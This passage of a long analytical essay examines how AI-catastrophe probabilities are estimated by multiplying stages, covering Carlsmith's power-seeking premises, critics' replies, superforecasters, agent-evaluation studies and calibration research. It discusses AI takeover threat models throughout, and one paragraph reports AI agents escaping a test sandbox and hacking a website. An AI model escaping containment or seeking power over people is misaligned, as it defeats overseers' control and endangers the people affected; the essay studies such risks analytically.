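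The premises may also be less independent than they look. If Thorstad learned that safe systems were much harder to build, and that misaligned ones had already done $1 trillion of damage, he would know that his view of AI had been badly wrong. He should then be less sure that humans would keep their power, unless his reasons for thinking so don't depend on how AI systems behave. Raising his probability that humans would lose power from 0.5 to 50 per cent would make his total a hundred times as large, although it would still be only about 1 in 45,000.

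Two people can also have the same total for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace and the anonymous reviewer in the table both came to 2 per cent. Wallace thought there was only a 10 per cent chance that APS systems would be possible by 2070, but a 95 per cent chance of $1 trillion of damage if the conditions before it were met. The anonymous reviewer gave 90 per cent and 10 per cent for the same two premises. If engineers built an APS system tomorrow, Wallace's estimate of the chance that humanity loses power would rise to 17 per cent, while the anonymous reviewer's would only rise from 2.3 to 2.5 per cent.

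Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44 per cent, but he gave an overall probability of 65 per cent. He was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and evidently did not treat the product as his final estimate.

### Does catastrophe or survival need more to go right?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Soares makes the same complaint about the method in more detail. He argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain will give each premise a probability near one half, so that six premises multiply to about 1.6 per cent and three to 12.5 per cent. He notes that Carlsmith's 5 per cent is close to the geometric mean of these two figures.

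Most of the gap between Soares and Carlsmith, however, comes from disagreements about AI rather than about arithmetic. Soares put the probability of APS systems by 2070 at 85 per cent, then gave 95 per cent to safe ones being much harder to build and 95 per cent to a catastrophe after that, for a product of 77 per cent. He expected AI companies to deploy visibly unsafe systems and governments to ignore warnings, as he thought they had done with pandemics. He also thought few systems would be able to do $1 trillion of damage but unable to kill everyone. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this last point and was considering raising his probability of loss of power to reflect the correlation.

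Soares then tried the six-premise version himself, predicting that his total would fall. He quickly wrote down 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 per cent, which multiply to 69 per cent, down from 77 with the shorter list. So even someone watching for the bias can give a lower estimate when using a longer list, though this eight-point drop is much smaller than the difference between 77 and 5 per cent.

His more interesting objection is that Carlsmith chose which side had to satisfy a long list of conditions. In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe needs six things to happen, and humanity is safe if any one of them fails. Soares offers a list for the other side. To survive until 2070, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research community that takes the problem seriously and is competent to deal with it. Somebody trying to sound uncertain might give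 these 50, 75 and 60 per cent (not Soares's own numbers), which makes the chance of survival 22.5 per cent. Rewording Carlsmith's premises positively doesn't answer this objection, because the reworded list still gives humanity six ways to be safe.

Carlsmith replied that survival doesn't strictly need all three of those conditions. A mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem, for instance, and humanity might survive even if it had less than 20 years. Suppose that humanity is certain to survive if all three conditions hold, and survives with probability *s* if at least one fails. The total chance of survival is then

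0.225 + 0.775*s*.

If *s* is zero, this is 22.5 per cent. If *s* is one half, it is 61 per cent, and an *s* of about 94 per cent would give Carlsmith's 95 per cent. So the disagreement is really about *s*, which isn't on either list. It can't be zero, because even if the research went badly, people would survive the risk until 2070 if nobody could build APS systems by then. Soares gave a 15 per cent chance that nobody could.

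Carlsmith thinks that some claims do require many things to happen, and that a good argument should include all of those conditions. His example is the prediction that you will win the lottery and, soon afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Anyone judging that prediction should break it into parts. If several conditions share a cause, he would make that cause a separate premise. He also doubts that his list leaves out most of the danger, because almost any scenario in which AI systems take over involves $1 trillion of damage and a loss of human power.

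Lifland, a forecaster, put the objection in terms of board games, in which players often think about how to reach a position from which they are likely to win. He thinks humanity should look for a similar position, in which it is very unlikely that *anyone* will deploy an AI system that takes over. Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to imagine one system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it would disempower humanity, so they may forget how many developers there could be. If 20 developers each had an independent 95 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all of them would avoid it would be only 36 per cent. Developers who learn from each other's accidents would do better than that. Carlsmith agreed that a lasting solution has to cover every developer, but he thought that estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too many other problems, including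 people misusing AI systems that work as intended.

Lifland's point also makes the dispute about lists easier to understand. Carlsmith's premises must all hold, but some of them can come true in many ways. His fourth premise is about *some* deployed systems, so one careless developer's systems could be enough to make it true. In a fault tree, this would be an "or" gate feeding into the "and" gate. A reader who judges that premise by imagining one typical developer will give it too low a probability, whether the argument's long list contains the conditions for catastrophe or the conditions for avoiding it.

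### The superforecasters' answers

A *superforecaster* is someone with an excellent record in tournaments that ask about events in the near future. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review the report. The superforecasters answered alone, then discussed their answers as a team. They could revise their answers one last time in May 2023, and Good Judgment took the median of their latest answers. Carlsmith published the results with his own commentary. In the table, each "product so far" is the product of the numbers up to and including that row.

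| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems possible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe ones much harder | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| This is a catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first half of the list. They thought it twice as likely as he did that people would have strong incentives to build APS systems and would find safe ones much harder to build. Their probability for $1 trillion of damage was similar to his. They differed from him most on what would happen next, giving a 5 per cent probability to a permanent loss of human power where he gave 40. They were also much less sure that such a loss would be a catastrophe.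 Carlsmith considers this largely a question of ethics, on which he saw less reason to defer to forecasters.

Their stated probability for all six premises together was 1 per cent, about five times the product. This may not be a mistake, because the median answers to different questions can come from different people, and multiplying them can give a total that few of the forecasters would accept. For example, if three people judge two stages, one might give 90 and 10 per cent, another 10 and 90, and the third 10 and 10. The median for each stage is 10 per cent, so the product of the medians is 1 per cent, but two of the three people's own answers multiply to 9 per cent.

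The product of the medians can also be higher than the median total. For the nine reviewers in the earlier table, the median probabilities for the six premises are 65, 80, 65, 63, 50 and 90 per cent, which multiply to 9.6 per cent. The median of their stated totals is 3.5 per cent. A product of medians is therefore not a reliable measure of a group's view.

The superforecasters may also have thought, like Kokotajlo, that multiplying gave too low an answer. Good Judgment asked them whether, and in which direction, their direct estimate differed from their product. Carlsmith reports the gap between the medians without explaining it. It could have come from the way medians combine, from a difference between direct and multiplied estimates, or from both.

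Two further questions asked for more direct judgments. The superforecasters gave a 40 per cent chance that somebody would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. If that happened, they gave a 6 per cent chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these make 2.4 per cent, more than ten times the product of the six medians. The later deadline could account for much of that difference, since it allows another 130 years for something to go wrong. The six premises also exclude some routes to catastrophe. The answers are therefore consistent with each other, but a reader who saw only the 0.2 per cent would get a very different impression of what the same group believed. (It is also a little odd that they gave APS systems by 2070 an 80 per cent chance, twice as high as AGI. Carlsmith notes that the definitions differ, but wonders whether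 they differ by that much.)

Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only slightly in response. The written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far a good record on short-run questions carries over to events decades away. He had also expected many thoughtful people to be less worried than he was. But he accepted that if high numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, low ones should make him at least somewhat less confident.

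### What later evidence bears on

Carlsmith wrote in 2021 about systems that did not yet exist, but some of the behaviour he described has since occurred on a small scale. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a *sandbox*, an isolated environment for testing, and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. His second premise is also more likely now that a leading company is building capable agents, because his main doubt about it was that specialised tools would do the work instead.

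The incident's effect on the premise about $1 trillion of damage is less obvious. It makes it harder to argue that AI systems will never act in seriously unintended ways. But the damage was nowhere near $1 trillion, and the agents escaped from a test, whereas the premise is about deployed systems. Carlsmith had also expected "warning shots" of this kind, and he gave the premise only 65 per cent partly because people might respond to small failures in time to prevent large ones. An incident like this should therefore raise the estimate if people carry on as before, and could lower it if they become much more careful.

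Some evidence supports each side. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. That supports the view that safe systems are hard to build, although Carlsmith's premise is the narrower claim that they are harder to build than misaligned systems that look attractive. Pachocki also expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. If they do, Soares will have been too pessimistic about how people respond to warnings, but Pachocki's hope is weak evidence that they will. Nothing so far tests whether humanity could recover after $1 trillion of damage, the question on which the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagreed most.

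Carlsmith's most recent public estimate seems to be from November 2025, when he was leaving Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic. In Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That is consistent with his 2022 figure of over 10 per cent. But he set no deadline this time and did not limit the claim to his six premises, so we can't tell from the two figures whether his estimate for 2070 has changed.

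## How people judge the separate stages

Carlsmith, Kokotajlo and Soares all worried that listing premises can make an estimate too low. The best-known version of this complaint comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works and named the *multiple-stage fallacy*. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes three main faults he finds in such estimates.

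One mistake is failing to update on the earlier stages. Someone judging the fifth stage of a catastrophe has to imagine a world where the first four have happened, including some she thought unlikely, and ask what else would be different there. It is much easier to picture the present world with four facts added. She can make this mistake even if she knows the chain rule, because an imagined surprise seems to change people's minds less than a real one.

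The other two faults are giving middling probabilities to everything and treating optional stages as required. Yudkowsky adds that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages. He calls this way of estimating "a doomed methodology" and recommends giving it up.

Treating optional stages as required always lowers the final probability, but assigning middling probabilities to stages, or failing to update on earlier stages having happened, can raise or lower it. Whether multiplying stages generally gives low answers therefore depends on how people judge stages in practice. Yudkowsky's argument that it does rests mainly on two examples.

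### Six stages for Donald Trump

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at 2 per cent and wrote that he was "almost certainly doomed, sooner or later". Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame at the party convention. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) quotes Silver's explanation that he got 2 per cent by giving Trump a 50 per cent chance at each stage. Six halves multiply to 1.6 per cent.

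Trump's nomination is some evidence against Silver's 2 per cent forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. A forecaster who gives 2 per cent to each of fifty long shots should expect one of them to succeed. Suppose a critic thinks that the events Silver rates at 2 per cent happen 12 per cent of the time. Trump's win is six times as likely if the critic is right, so it multiplies the odds in her favour by six. Someone who was ten times as confident in Silver as in the critic before the win should still favour Silver, but only by 10 to 6.

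Critics also picked this forecast partly because it failed. Silver had compared Trump with Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann (Morris, 2016), who had both faded. If Trump had faded too, hardly anyone would remember the six stages.

In August 2015, Silver gave Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the nomination. Yudkowsky allows on Arbital that a low forecast may have been reasonable then, even though Trump won. But by late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75 per cent chance of the nomination, while Silver's numbers for the last two stages multiply to 25 per cent. Yudkowsky argues that Silver had not imagined how strong a candidate Trump would have to be to get that far.

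That comparison is informative but not decisive either. In 2015 Silver had to average over every way Trump might survive four stages, including narrow escapes against a strong rival. By March the traders knew how those stages had actually gone. If the correct average was 25 per cent, the markets could still have reached 75 per cent in up to a third of those cases, provided they were near zero in the rest.

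Silver's total could also have been right even if his estimates for the separate stages were wrong. Giving Trump 38 per cent at each of the first four stages and 87 per cent at each of the last two produces the same 1.6 per cent. So the events of March are stronger evidence against Silver's numbers for the last two stages than against his overall forecast.

Silver decided that the forecast had been a mistake. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, quotes his view that 2 or 5 per cent was too low and that 10 or 15 per cent would have been "entirely appropriate". Six stages at 70 per cent each multiply to about 12 per cent, so raising the probability of each stage from 50 to 70 per cent is enough to make this correction. According to Morris, Silver had already raised his estimate to 12 or 13 per cent by early January 2016.

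Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* also quotes Silver admitting that the early odds had not come from a statistical model. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agrees, and argues that the data had pointed towards Trump for a long time. Six obstacles are unlikely to be equally hard, so Silver's use of 50 per cent for all of them suggests that he had not really estimated each one separately. Yudkowsky's complaint about middling probabilities fits this case well.

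The complaint about optional stages applies less well. Arbital points out that Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, so the sixth stage never really took place. But the chain rule can handle that, because an estimator who conditions properly will put a candidate's chance of getting through the convention close to 1 once he has a clear majority of delegates.

### Thirty-one ways for cryonics to fail

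Yudkowsky's other example was *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), by the blogger Jeff Kaufman. Cryonics is freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman wanted to know whether it was worth about $300 a year. His acquaintances had guessed chances of success from 1 in 2 to less than 1 in a million, without giving him reasons. He would have paid at most $10,000 a year for certain revival, so cryonics needed at least a 1 in 33 chance of working to be worth the price.

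Kaufman listed 31 things that could go wrong, including botched paperwork, a nuclear war and a future ban on running people as computer simulations. He then multiplied the chances of avoiding each one. With a list that long, small differences in the average risk per entry greatly change the result. An average risk of 5 per cent gives a 20 per cent chance of revival, while 15 per cent gives a 0.6 per cent chance, well below his threshold.

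In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman answers the charges one at a time. He had estimated each probability on the assumption that none of the earlier problems had happened, and had said so in a footnote. He concedes that it is very hard to account for everything that the success of all the earlier steps would imply, and that this is a reason to trust such predictions less. But he had tried to do so. For instance, he thought it unlikely that simulating him would be too expensive, because a civilisation able to read information out of a frozen brain would probably have cheap and powerful computers.

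On optional stages, he saw only one main route to revival, which was simulating the brain. He gave repairing the frozen body directly less than a 0.1 per cent chance because the chemicals used in freezing are so toxic. He also denies being a motivated sceptic, saying he had wanted cryonics to work and had fixed his threshold before building the model.

Kaufman's defence is weakest on moderate probabilities. The original list had four separate entries for "other", and he admits that his early numbers gave a 75 per cent chance of failing for one of these unnamed reasons. Four entries at about 29 per cent each would give that total, though none looks unreasonable on its own. He says that he later corrected this, and that Yudkowsky still regarded the list as a trick.

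The case for such lists doesn't depend on Kaufman's numbers. If all 31 steps are necessary, the acquaintance who guessed 1 in 2 implicitly gave them an average success rate of about 98 per cent, probably without noticing. The steps would all have to happen whether or not the forecaster wrote them down. The chain rule is exact, so someone who rejects the product has to reject one of its factors or find a route to the outcome that the list leaves out.

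A written list of stages also lets other people correct the estimate for a particular stage, which they could not do with a single overall guess such as 1 in 2. Kaufman had given a 40 per cent chance that the company would accidentally let him thaw. He cut the figure to 5 per cent after a reader pointed out that a frozen body warms slowly and can survive a short power cut. That correction raised his estimated chance of revival by 58 per cent.

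Kaufman also points to businesses, which often estimate what share of potential customers will buy something by multiplying the rates at each step of the process. He says this works much better than guessing the final rate. It probably does, but a business can measure how many of the people who reach one step go on to the next, so its rates are already conditional, like those from the engineer's simulated earthquakes. Silver and Kaufman had no way to measure their stages like this.

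### Wholes that seem too likely

Two examples chosen by a critic don't establish a general bias, and nobody can yet check one of them. Psychologists have run experiments on how people judge compound events, and one of their best-known results seems to contradict Yudkowsky.

Maya Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, asked people which of two events they would rather bet on. One was drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The other was drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag in which 90 per cent were red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although the chance of winning that bet was about 48 per cent (0.9<sup>7</sup>), compared with 50 per cent for the single draw.

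She also offered a disjunctive bet, in which 10 per cent of the marbles were red and people won if at least one of seven draws was red. The chance of winning was 52 per cent, but most people preferred the bet on a single draw with a 50 per cent chance. They overestimated the probability of the conjunction and underestimated that of the disjunction. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman explained both results by anchoring. People start from the probability of success on each of the seven draws, which is 90 per cent in the conjunctive bet and 10 per cent in the disjunctive one, and don't move far enough away from it.

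The true probabilities of these bets were only two percentage points away from 50 per cent, so the choices show the direction of the error better than its size. Still, if people judge catastrophes the way they judged the marble bets, they will tend to overestimate the probability of a six-stage catastrophe when they judge it as a whole, which is a reason to split it into stages.

Bar-Hillel's finding and Yudkowsky's complaint are compatible because they concern different tasks. Bar-Hillel's subjects knew the probability of each draw and had to combine the draws in their heads, which people do badly. Someone estimating a risk from a list of stages can combine the probabilities with a calculator, but has to estimate each one. If those estimates are too close to 50%, multiplying them compounds the errors, even though the arithmetic is correct.

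The same person can easily overestimate a catastrophe's probability when she judges it as a whole and underestimate it when she multiplies her estimates for the separate stages. Suppose a catastrophe has seven stages, each with a true conditional probability of 0.9, so that its probability is 48 per cent. Asked for the overall probability, she stays too close to 90 per cent and says 60. When she later judges the stages separately, she is reluctant to go above 0.8 for any of them, so she gives each one 0.8 and gets 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or 21 per cent.

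Choosing a figure between her two answers would help here, but if the true probability of each stage were 0.7, the whole would have a probability of 8 per cent and both answers would be too high.

### How a list changes the answer

A list like Kaufman's is a conjunction of 31 things that must all go right for revival to succeed, which makes it also a disjunction of 31 possible failures, any one of which would prevent revival. How people judge a list of possible failures therefore matters a great deal.

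In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch. Other people saw a version without three of the named branches. They should have added the missing causes' shares to "all other problems".

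People who saw the full diagram gave "all other problems" 7.8 per cent. People who saw a version with three branches missing gave it 14.0 per cent, but should have given it 46.8 to be consistent with the first group. When a different three branches were missing, people gave it 22.7 per cent instead of 61.1. Experienced mechanics also did not fully allow for the missing branches. A catch-all entry for "other" is therefore poor protection against forgotten causes, whether they are ways for cryonics to fail or routes to a catastrophe.

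This also helps anyone who wants to influence the answer. In the same study, people attributed more of the failures to a branch when it was split into two. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, call this *unpacking*. They asked Stanford students what share of American deaths had natural causes, and the average answer was 58 per cent. When students instead judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73 per cent. For unnatural causes, the average was 32 per cent as a single category, but separate answers for accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes added up to 53 per cent.

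More than nine in ten American deaths had natural causes, so the students' original estimate was too low for natural deaths and too high for unnatural ones. Unpacking raised both estimates, which made the first more accurate and the second less accurate.

Unpacking *failure* into many entries should thus make success look less likely, which is what Yudkowsky suspected of Kaufman's list. A commenter on Kaufman's follow-up, *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, asked whether we can infer from this that people who see fewer ways to fail are wrong. The commenter wanted an experiment that added spurious categories, or split real ones much more finely than necessary, to see what happened to "other problems". The fault-tree results show that people neglect what a list omits, but they don't show how long a list should be, so the experiment would be worth doing.

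The same effect can raise an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Someone who unpacks the collapse of civilisation into twenty separate ways it could happen will probably reach a higher total than if she had estimated collapse in general. Listing twenty safeguards that would all have to fail will probably lower the estimate, and people can bias their estimates in either direction without intending to.

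Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, studied when splitting a problem into parts improves accuracy. They first reanalysed two earlier studies, in which people estimated quantities either directly or by multiplying parts. Decomposition was more accurate for nine problems where the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but not for six others. In new experiments, 280 people then made 1,078 estimates across ten problems. Decomposition again helped with extreme and uncertain quantities, but often made other estimates worse.

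The probability of human extinction seems extreme and uncertain, so this result gives some support for splitting it into stages. But the result may not carry over. Decomposition helps with problems like estimating the number of piano tuners in a city partly because the parts are more familiar than the whole, and the later stages of a catastrophe are often as unfamiliar as the catastrophe itself.

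### Subtasks and whole tasks

None of these experiments compared a product of stage probabilities with how often the whole chain occurred. Researchers can make that comparison with AI agents, because they can run an agent on the same task as often as they like.

A group at Google DeepMind proposed estimating how likely AI agents are to show rare and dangerous abilities by dividing a task into *milestones*. The evaluator starts the agent at each milestone as if it had completed the earlier ones, measures how often it reaches the next, and multiplies these rates. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested this method on ten tasks that agents completed often enough for the success rate to be measured directly. Using agents built on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, they ran each whole task 100 times and collected 100 samples for each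 milestone.

The researchers graded the complete runs under two rules. The strict rule required the agent to submit the correct result for every milestone, in order, while the lenient rule required only a correct final answer.

| Task | Milestones | Estimate from milestones | Success, strict rule | Success, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scavenger hunt through files | 5 | 39% | 46% | 79% |
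| Freon volume | 2 | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Food sales | 2 | 77% | 73% | 95% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 3 | 32% | 38% | 48% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 67% | 72% | 76% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 18% | 20% | 25% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 25% | 27% | 29% |
| Debugging a program | 2 | 36% | 30% | 40% |
| Modifying a script twice | 2 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Repeated doubling | 8 | 95% | 96% | 96% |

The method did well under the strict rule. The average estimate was 44 per cent, the average success rate was 46 per cent, and only one task's success rate fell outside its 97.5 per cent interval. When only the final answer mattered, the average success rate was 58 per cent, all ten estimates were too low, and seven of the true rates fell outside their intervals.

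The evaluators measured each stage probability on runs that had passed the earlier milestones. The large gap under the lenient rule therefore comes mostly from treating optional stages as required, and has little to do with failing to update on earlier successes or with middling numbers. Agents often reached the right answer without submitting every intermediate result correctly and in order, and the product of the stage probabilities left those runs out. This happened even though the researchers had chosen highly sequential tasks, which favour the method. The freon task had only two milestones, and the estimate was still 35 points too low.

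The study also contains a clear example of the problem with moderate probabilities. In the second method that Højmark and colleagues tested, a human expert goes through the agent's possible next moves, from most to least likely, and picks the first that would help. If that is the *i*th move on the list, the step gets a probability of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). Even when the agent's most likely move would help, the step gets a probability of only one half.

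Repeated doubling is a trivial task in which the agent submits 1, doubles it, submits the result and so on. GPT-3.5 succeeded 96 per cent of the time, but the expert method estimated 0.4 per cent, the product of eight steps at one half each. The researchers note that an evaluator could halve any estimate by adding a pointless final step, such as printing "hello world", without making the task noticeably harder. A person who never gives any stage more than 50 per cent would make the same error.

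### Newer agents

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are old models, and ten small tasks are not many. Later tests have found large errors in both directions.

The biggest recent gap between predicted and observed success comes from *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents carry out long series of requests to other software. Each segment of a workflow appears both alone and as part of a chain. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 per cent of the segments when they appeared alone. Multiplying that rate predicts a success rate of about 35 per cent for chains of twenty, but GPT-5.5 completed 72.7 per cent of them. In pooled results from nine of the test's simulated environments, the predicted and observed rates were almost identical for chains of two segments, at about 84 per cent, but 33 percentage points apart for chains of twenty.

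Part of that gap may come from the grading, because a chain only had to pass the final checks and the earlier ones that later steps depended on, whereas a segment on its own had to pass all of its checks. If so, the product again counted some optional stages as required. The benchmark's other explanation is that the agents really are better at long chains than they would be if their errors were independent.

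An ability to repair mistakes would have that effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a run in which an agent is on track, in error or permanently failed. At each step, an agent on track makes an error with probability *q*. An agent in error gets back on track with probability *r* or fails permanently with probability *b*, so each error has an *r*/(*r* + *b*) chance of eventual repair. Suppose *q* is 5 per cent and *r* is four times *b*. Four in five errors then get repaired, and each step adds only about a 1 per cent risk of permanent failure. Over twenty steps, the chance of making no errors is 36 per cent, but the chance of avoiding permanent failure is above 80 per cent.

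However, the same paper cites 2,518 runs in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that agents which get most of the separate parts right frequently fail the whole task. This is consistent with multiplying, which also gives a low chance of success on long tasks. But the review also suggests that success over long runs falls faster than it would with a constant risk of error per step, because agents rarely detect and undo early mistakes. If so, multiplying success rates based on the early steps would overestimate the chance of completing the whole task.

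A product can also be too high because the list of stages leaves out the work of joining the parts together. *Imaging-101* (2026) tested agents on scientific imaging problems and graded their plans, their separate pieces of code and their final programs. Some programs failed even though the plan and all the pieces were correct, because the pieces did not fit together. But Claude Opus 4.6 also succeeded on 3 of the 22 tasks where both its plan and its pieces were wrong, after noticing and fixing the problems. An estimator who treated a correct plan and correct pieces as the two necessary stages would have missed both of these possibilities.

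*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of agents that work out sales tax in five required subtasks, points to a similar source of error in mistakes that arise when a result is passed from one subtask to the next. Lin and colleagues prove that even if the confidence in every step is perfectly calibrated, multiplying those confidences can give a badly calibrated total when the steps are dependent.

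### Failures that keep some progress

The milestone method also estimates the chance of success in one attempt, but someone worried about a disaster usually wants to know the chance over many attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that this chance depends heavily on how much progress is lost after a failure. Suppose a task has *k* stages, each with a small probability *p* of success, and the agent can make *B* attempts at single stages. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, its chance of finishing is about *Bp*<sup>*k*</sup>. If it keeps the stages it has already passed, the chance is about (*Bp*)<sup>*k*</sup>/*k*!.

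If each of four stages has a 1 per cent chance of success, an agent has a 1 in 100 million chance of passing all four without a failure. If it has twenty attempts, each at a single stage, and must start again after every failure, its chance of finishing is about 1 in 6 million. If it keeps its progress instead, its chance is about 1 in 23,000, although its chance at each stage is the same.

The researchers applied their analysis to a published evaluation in which two of Google's Gemini models had failed all ten tries at each of four milestones. If each failure erases all progress, this record shows with 97.5 per cent confidence, under the paper's assumptions, that the chance of completing the task over 169 attempts is at most 1 in 100. If the agent keeps its progress, the same forty failures support that claim for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that no hidden cause makes all the attempts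 succeed together, and that the agent has no other route to the goal.

A terrorist group that fails to release a pathogen may have to start over, but if it has published the recipe, the next group can begin at a later stage. People who estimate the probability of a catastrophe rarely say which of these two cases they have in mind.

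## What calibration studies show about small probabilities, and what they cannot show

People may give very small probabilities whether they judge a catastrophe as a whole or stage by stage. One way to learn how far to trust these estimates is to test people's calibration on questions with known answers. Psychologists have done this since the 1970s, and prediction markets now supply far more data than any laboratory could. But the data on forecasts are useful only down to probabilities of around 1 in 100, or at best a little above 1 in 1,000.

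### Botulism, heart disease and odds of a million to one

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people in Oregon how many Americans died per year from each of 41 causes. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told one group that motor accidents killed 50,000 people a year and the other that electrocution killed 1,000. The averages below are geometric means, which are less sensitive to a few wild guesses than ordinary averages are.

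| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate, motor-accident group | Average estimate, electrocution group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Syphilis | 410 | 717 | 338 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Both groups overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. Heart disease killed 369,000 times as many people as botulism, but only 68 times as many according to the motor-accident group's average estimates. The United States then had about 205 million people, so an American's yearly chance of dying of botulism was about 1 in 100 million, while the group's estimate implies about 1 in 540,000.

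The point where overestimates gave way to underestimates differed between the two groups, apparently because the researchers had mentioned a different number to each at the start. It was about 800 deaths a year in the motor-accident group and about 250 in the electrocution group, and one group overestimated deaths from syphilis while the other underestimated them. The study therefore doesn't imply that people overestimate everything rarer than some fixed probability, or that a one-in-a-million estimate for extinction must be too high.

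(Lichtenstein and her colleagues also concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes of death, such as homicide. Pachur, in *The perception of dramatic risks*, disputes this, blaming biased media rather than biased minds. The pattern in the table is a separate finding.)

A year earlier, three of the same researchers had published what looks like the opposite result in *Knowing with Certainty* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1977). People chose between two possible answers to a question and stated the odds that they had chosen correctly. When they gave odds of 1,000 to 1, they should have been wrong about once in a thousand answers, but they were wrong about 10 to 20 per cent of the time. When they gave odds of 1,000,000 to 1, they should have been wrong about once in a million answers, but they were wrong about 4 to 10 per cent of the time.

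So people gave too high a figure for rare causes of death, and too low a figure for the chance that they were mistaken.

### How random error produces both results

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three earlier studies and showed that the same data can show both overconfidence and underconfidence, depending on whether the analyst sorts the judgements by the true probability or by the stated one.

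A hypothetical forecaster judges 2,000 events. Half have a true probability of 1 in 1,000, and the other half 1 in 10. She knows which is which, but one time in a hundred she gives the other figure by mistake.

She overestimates events that really have a probability of 1 in 1,000 by a factor of about two. Her average answer for them is about 1 in 500, because she answers 1 in 10 for a few of them.

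Of the 1,000 events that she *called* 1 in 1,000, ten really have a probability of 1 in 10. On average, about one of those ten will happen, and so will about one of the other 990. That is about 1 in 500 for the whole group, so her stated probability is too low by a factor of two, even though she makes only occasional mistakes and has no bias in either direction.

The study of causes of death grouped its results by how common each cause really was, while the study of odds grouped them by the odds people gave. Someone who reads that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a million knows only the estimate, so the second study is closer to her situation. Because estimates contain random error, she should suspect that the number is too low, even though the same error makes people overestimate risks that really are tiny.

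Costello and Watts (2018), in *Probability Theory Plus Noise*, give a formula for the overestimates. They suppose that people judge a probability by recalling or imagining cases and counting the share in which the event happens, and that they miscount each case with some probability *d*. If the true probability is *P*, the average estimate is

(1 − 2*d*)*P* + *d*.

With a *d* of 1 per cent, an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000 gets an average estimate of 1.1 per cent, and one with a true probability of 1 in a million gets 1.0 per cent, so the thousandfold difference between them almost disappears in the estimates.

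Costello and Watts count the 1978 study among the findings that their model explains, but the model can't fully explain it. In the model, errors pull every estimate towards 50 per cent, so people should overestimate the probability of anything less likely than that. Heart disease caused well under half of American deaths, yet people underestimated it by a factor of 28. Their estimates seem to have moved towards the middle of the range they had in mind, rather than towards 50 per cent.

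Harvey (1997) objects that researchers who attribute overconfidence to random error are using the word for something quite different from what psychologists set out to explain. The distinction matters most when correcting estimates, because averaging several people's independent judgements reduces random error but not a bias they share.

### Cheap contracts in prediction markets

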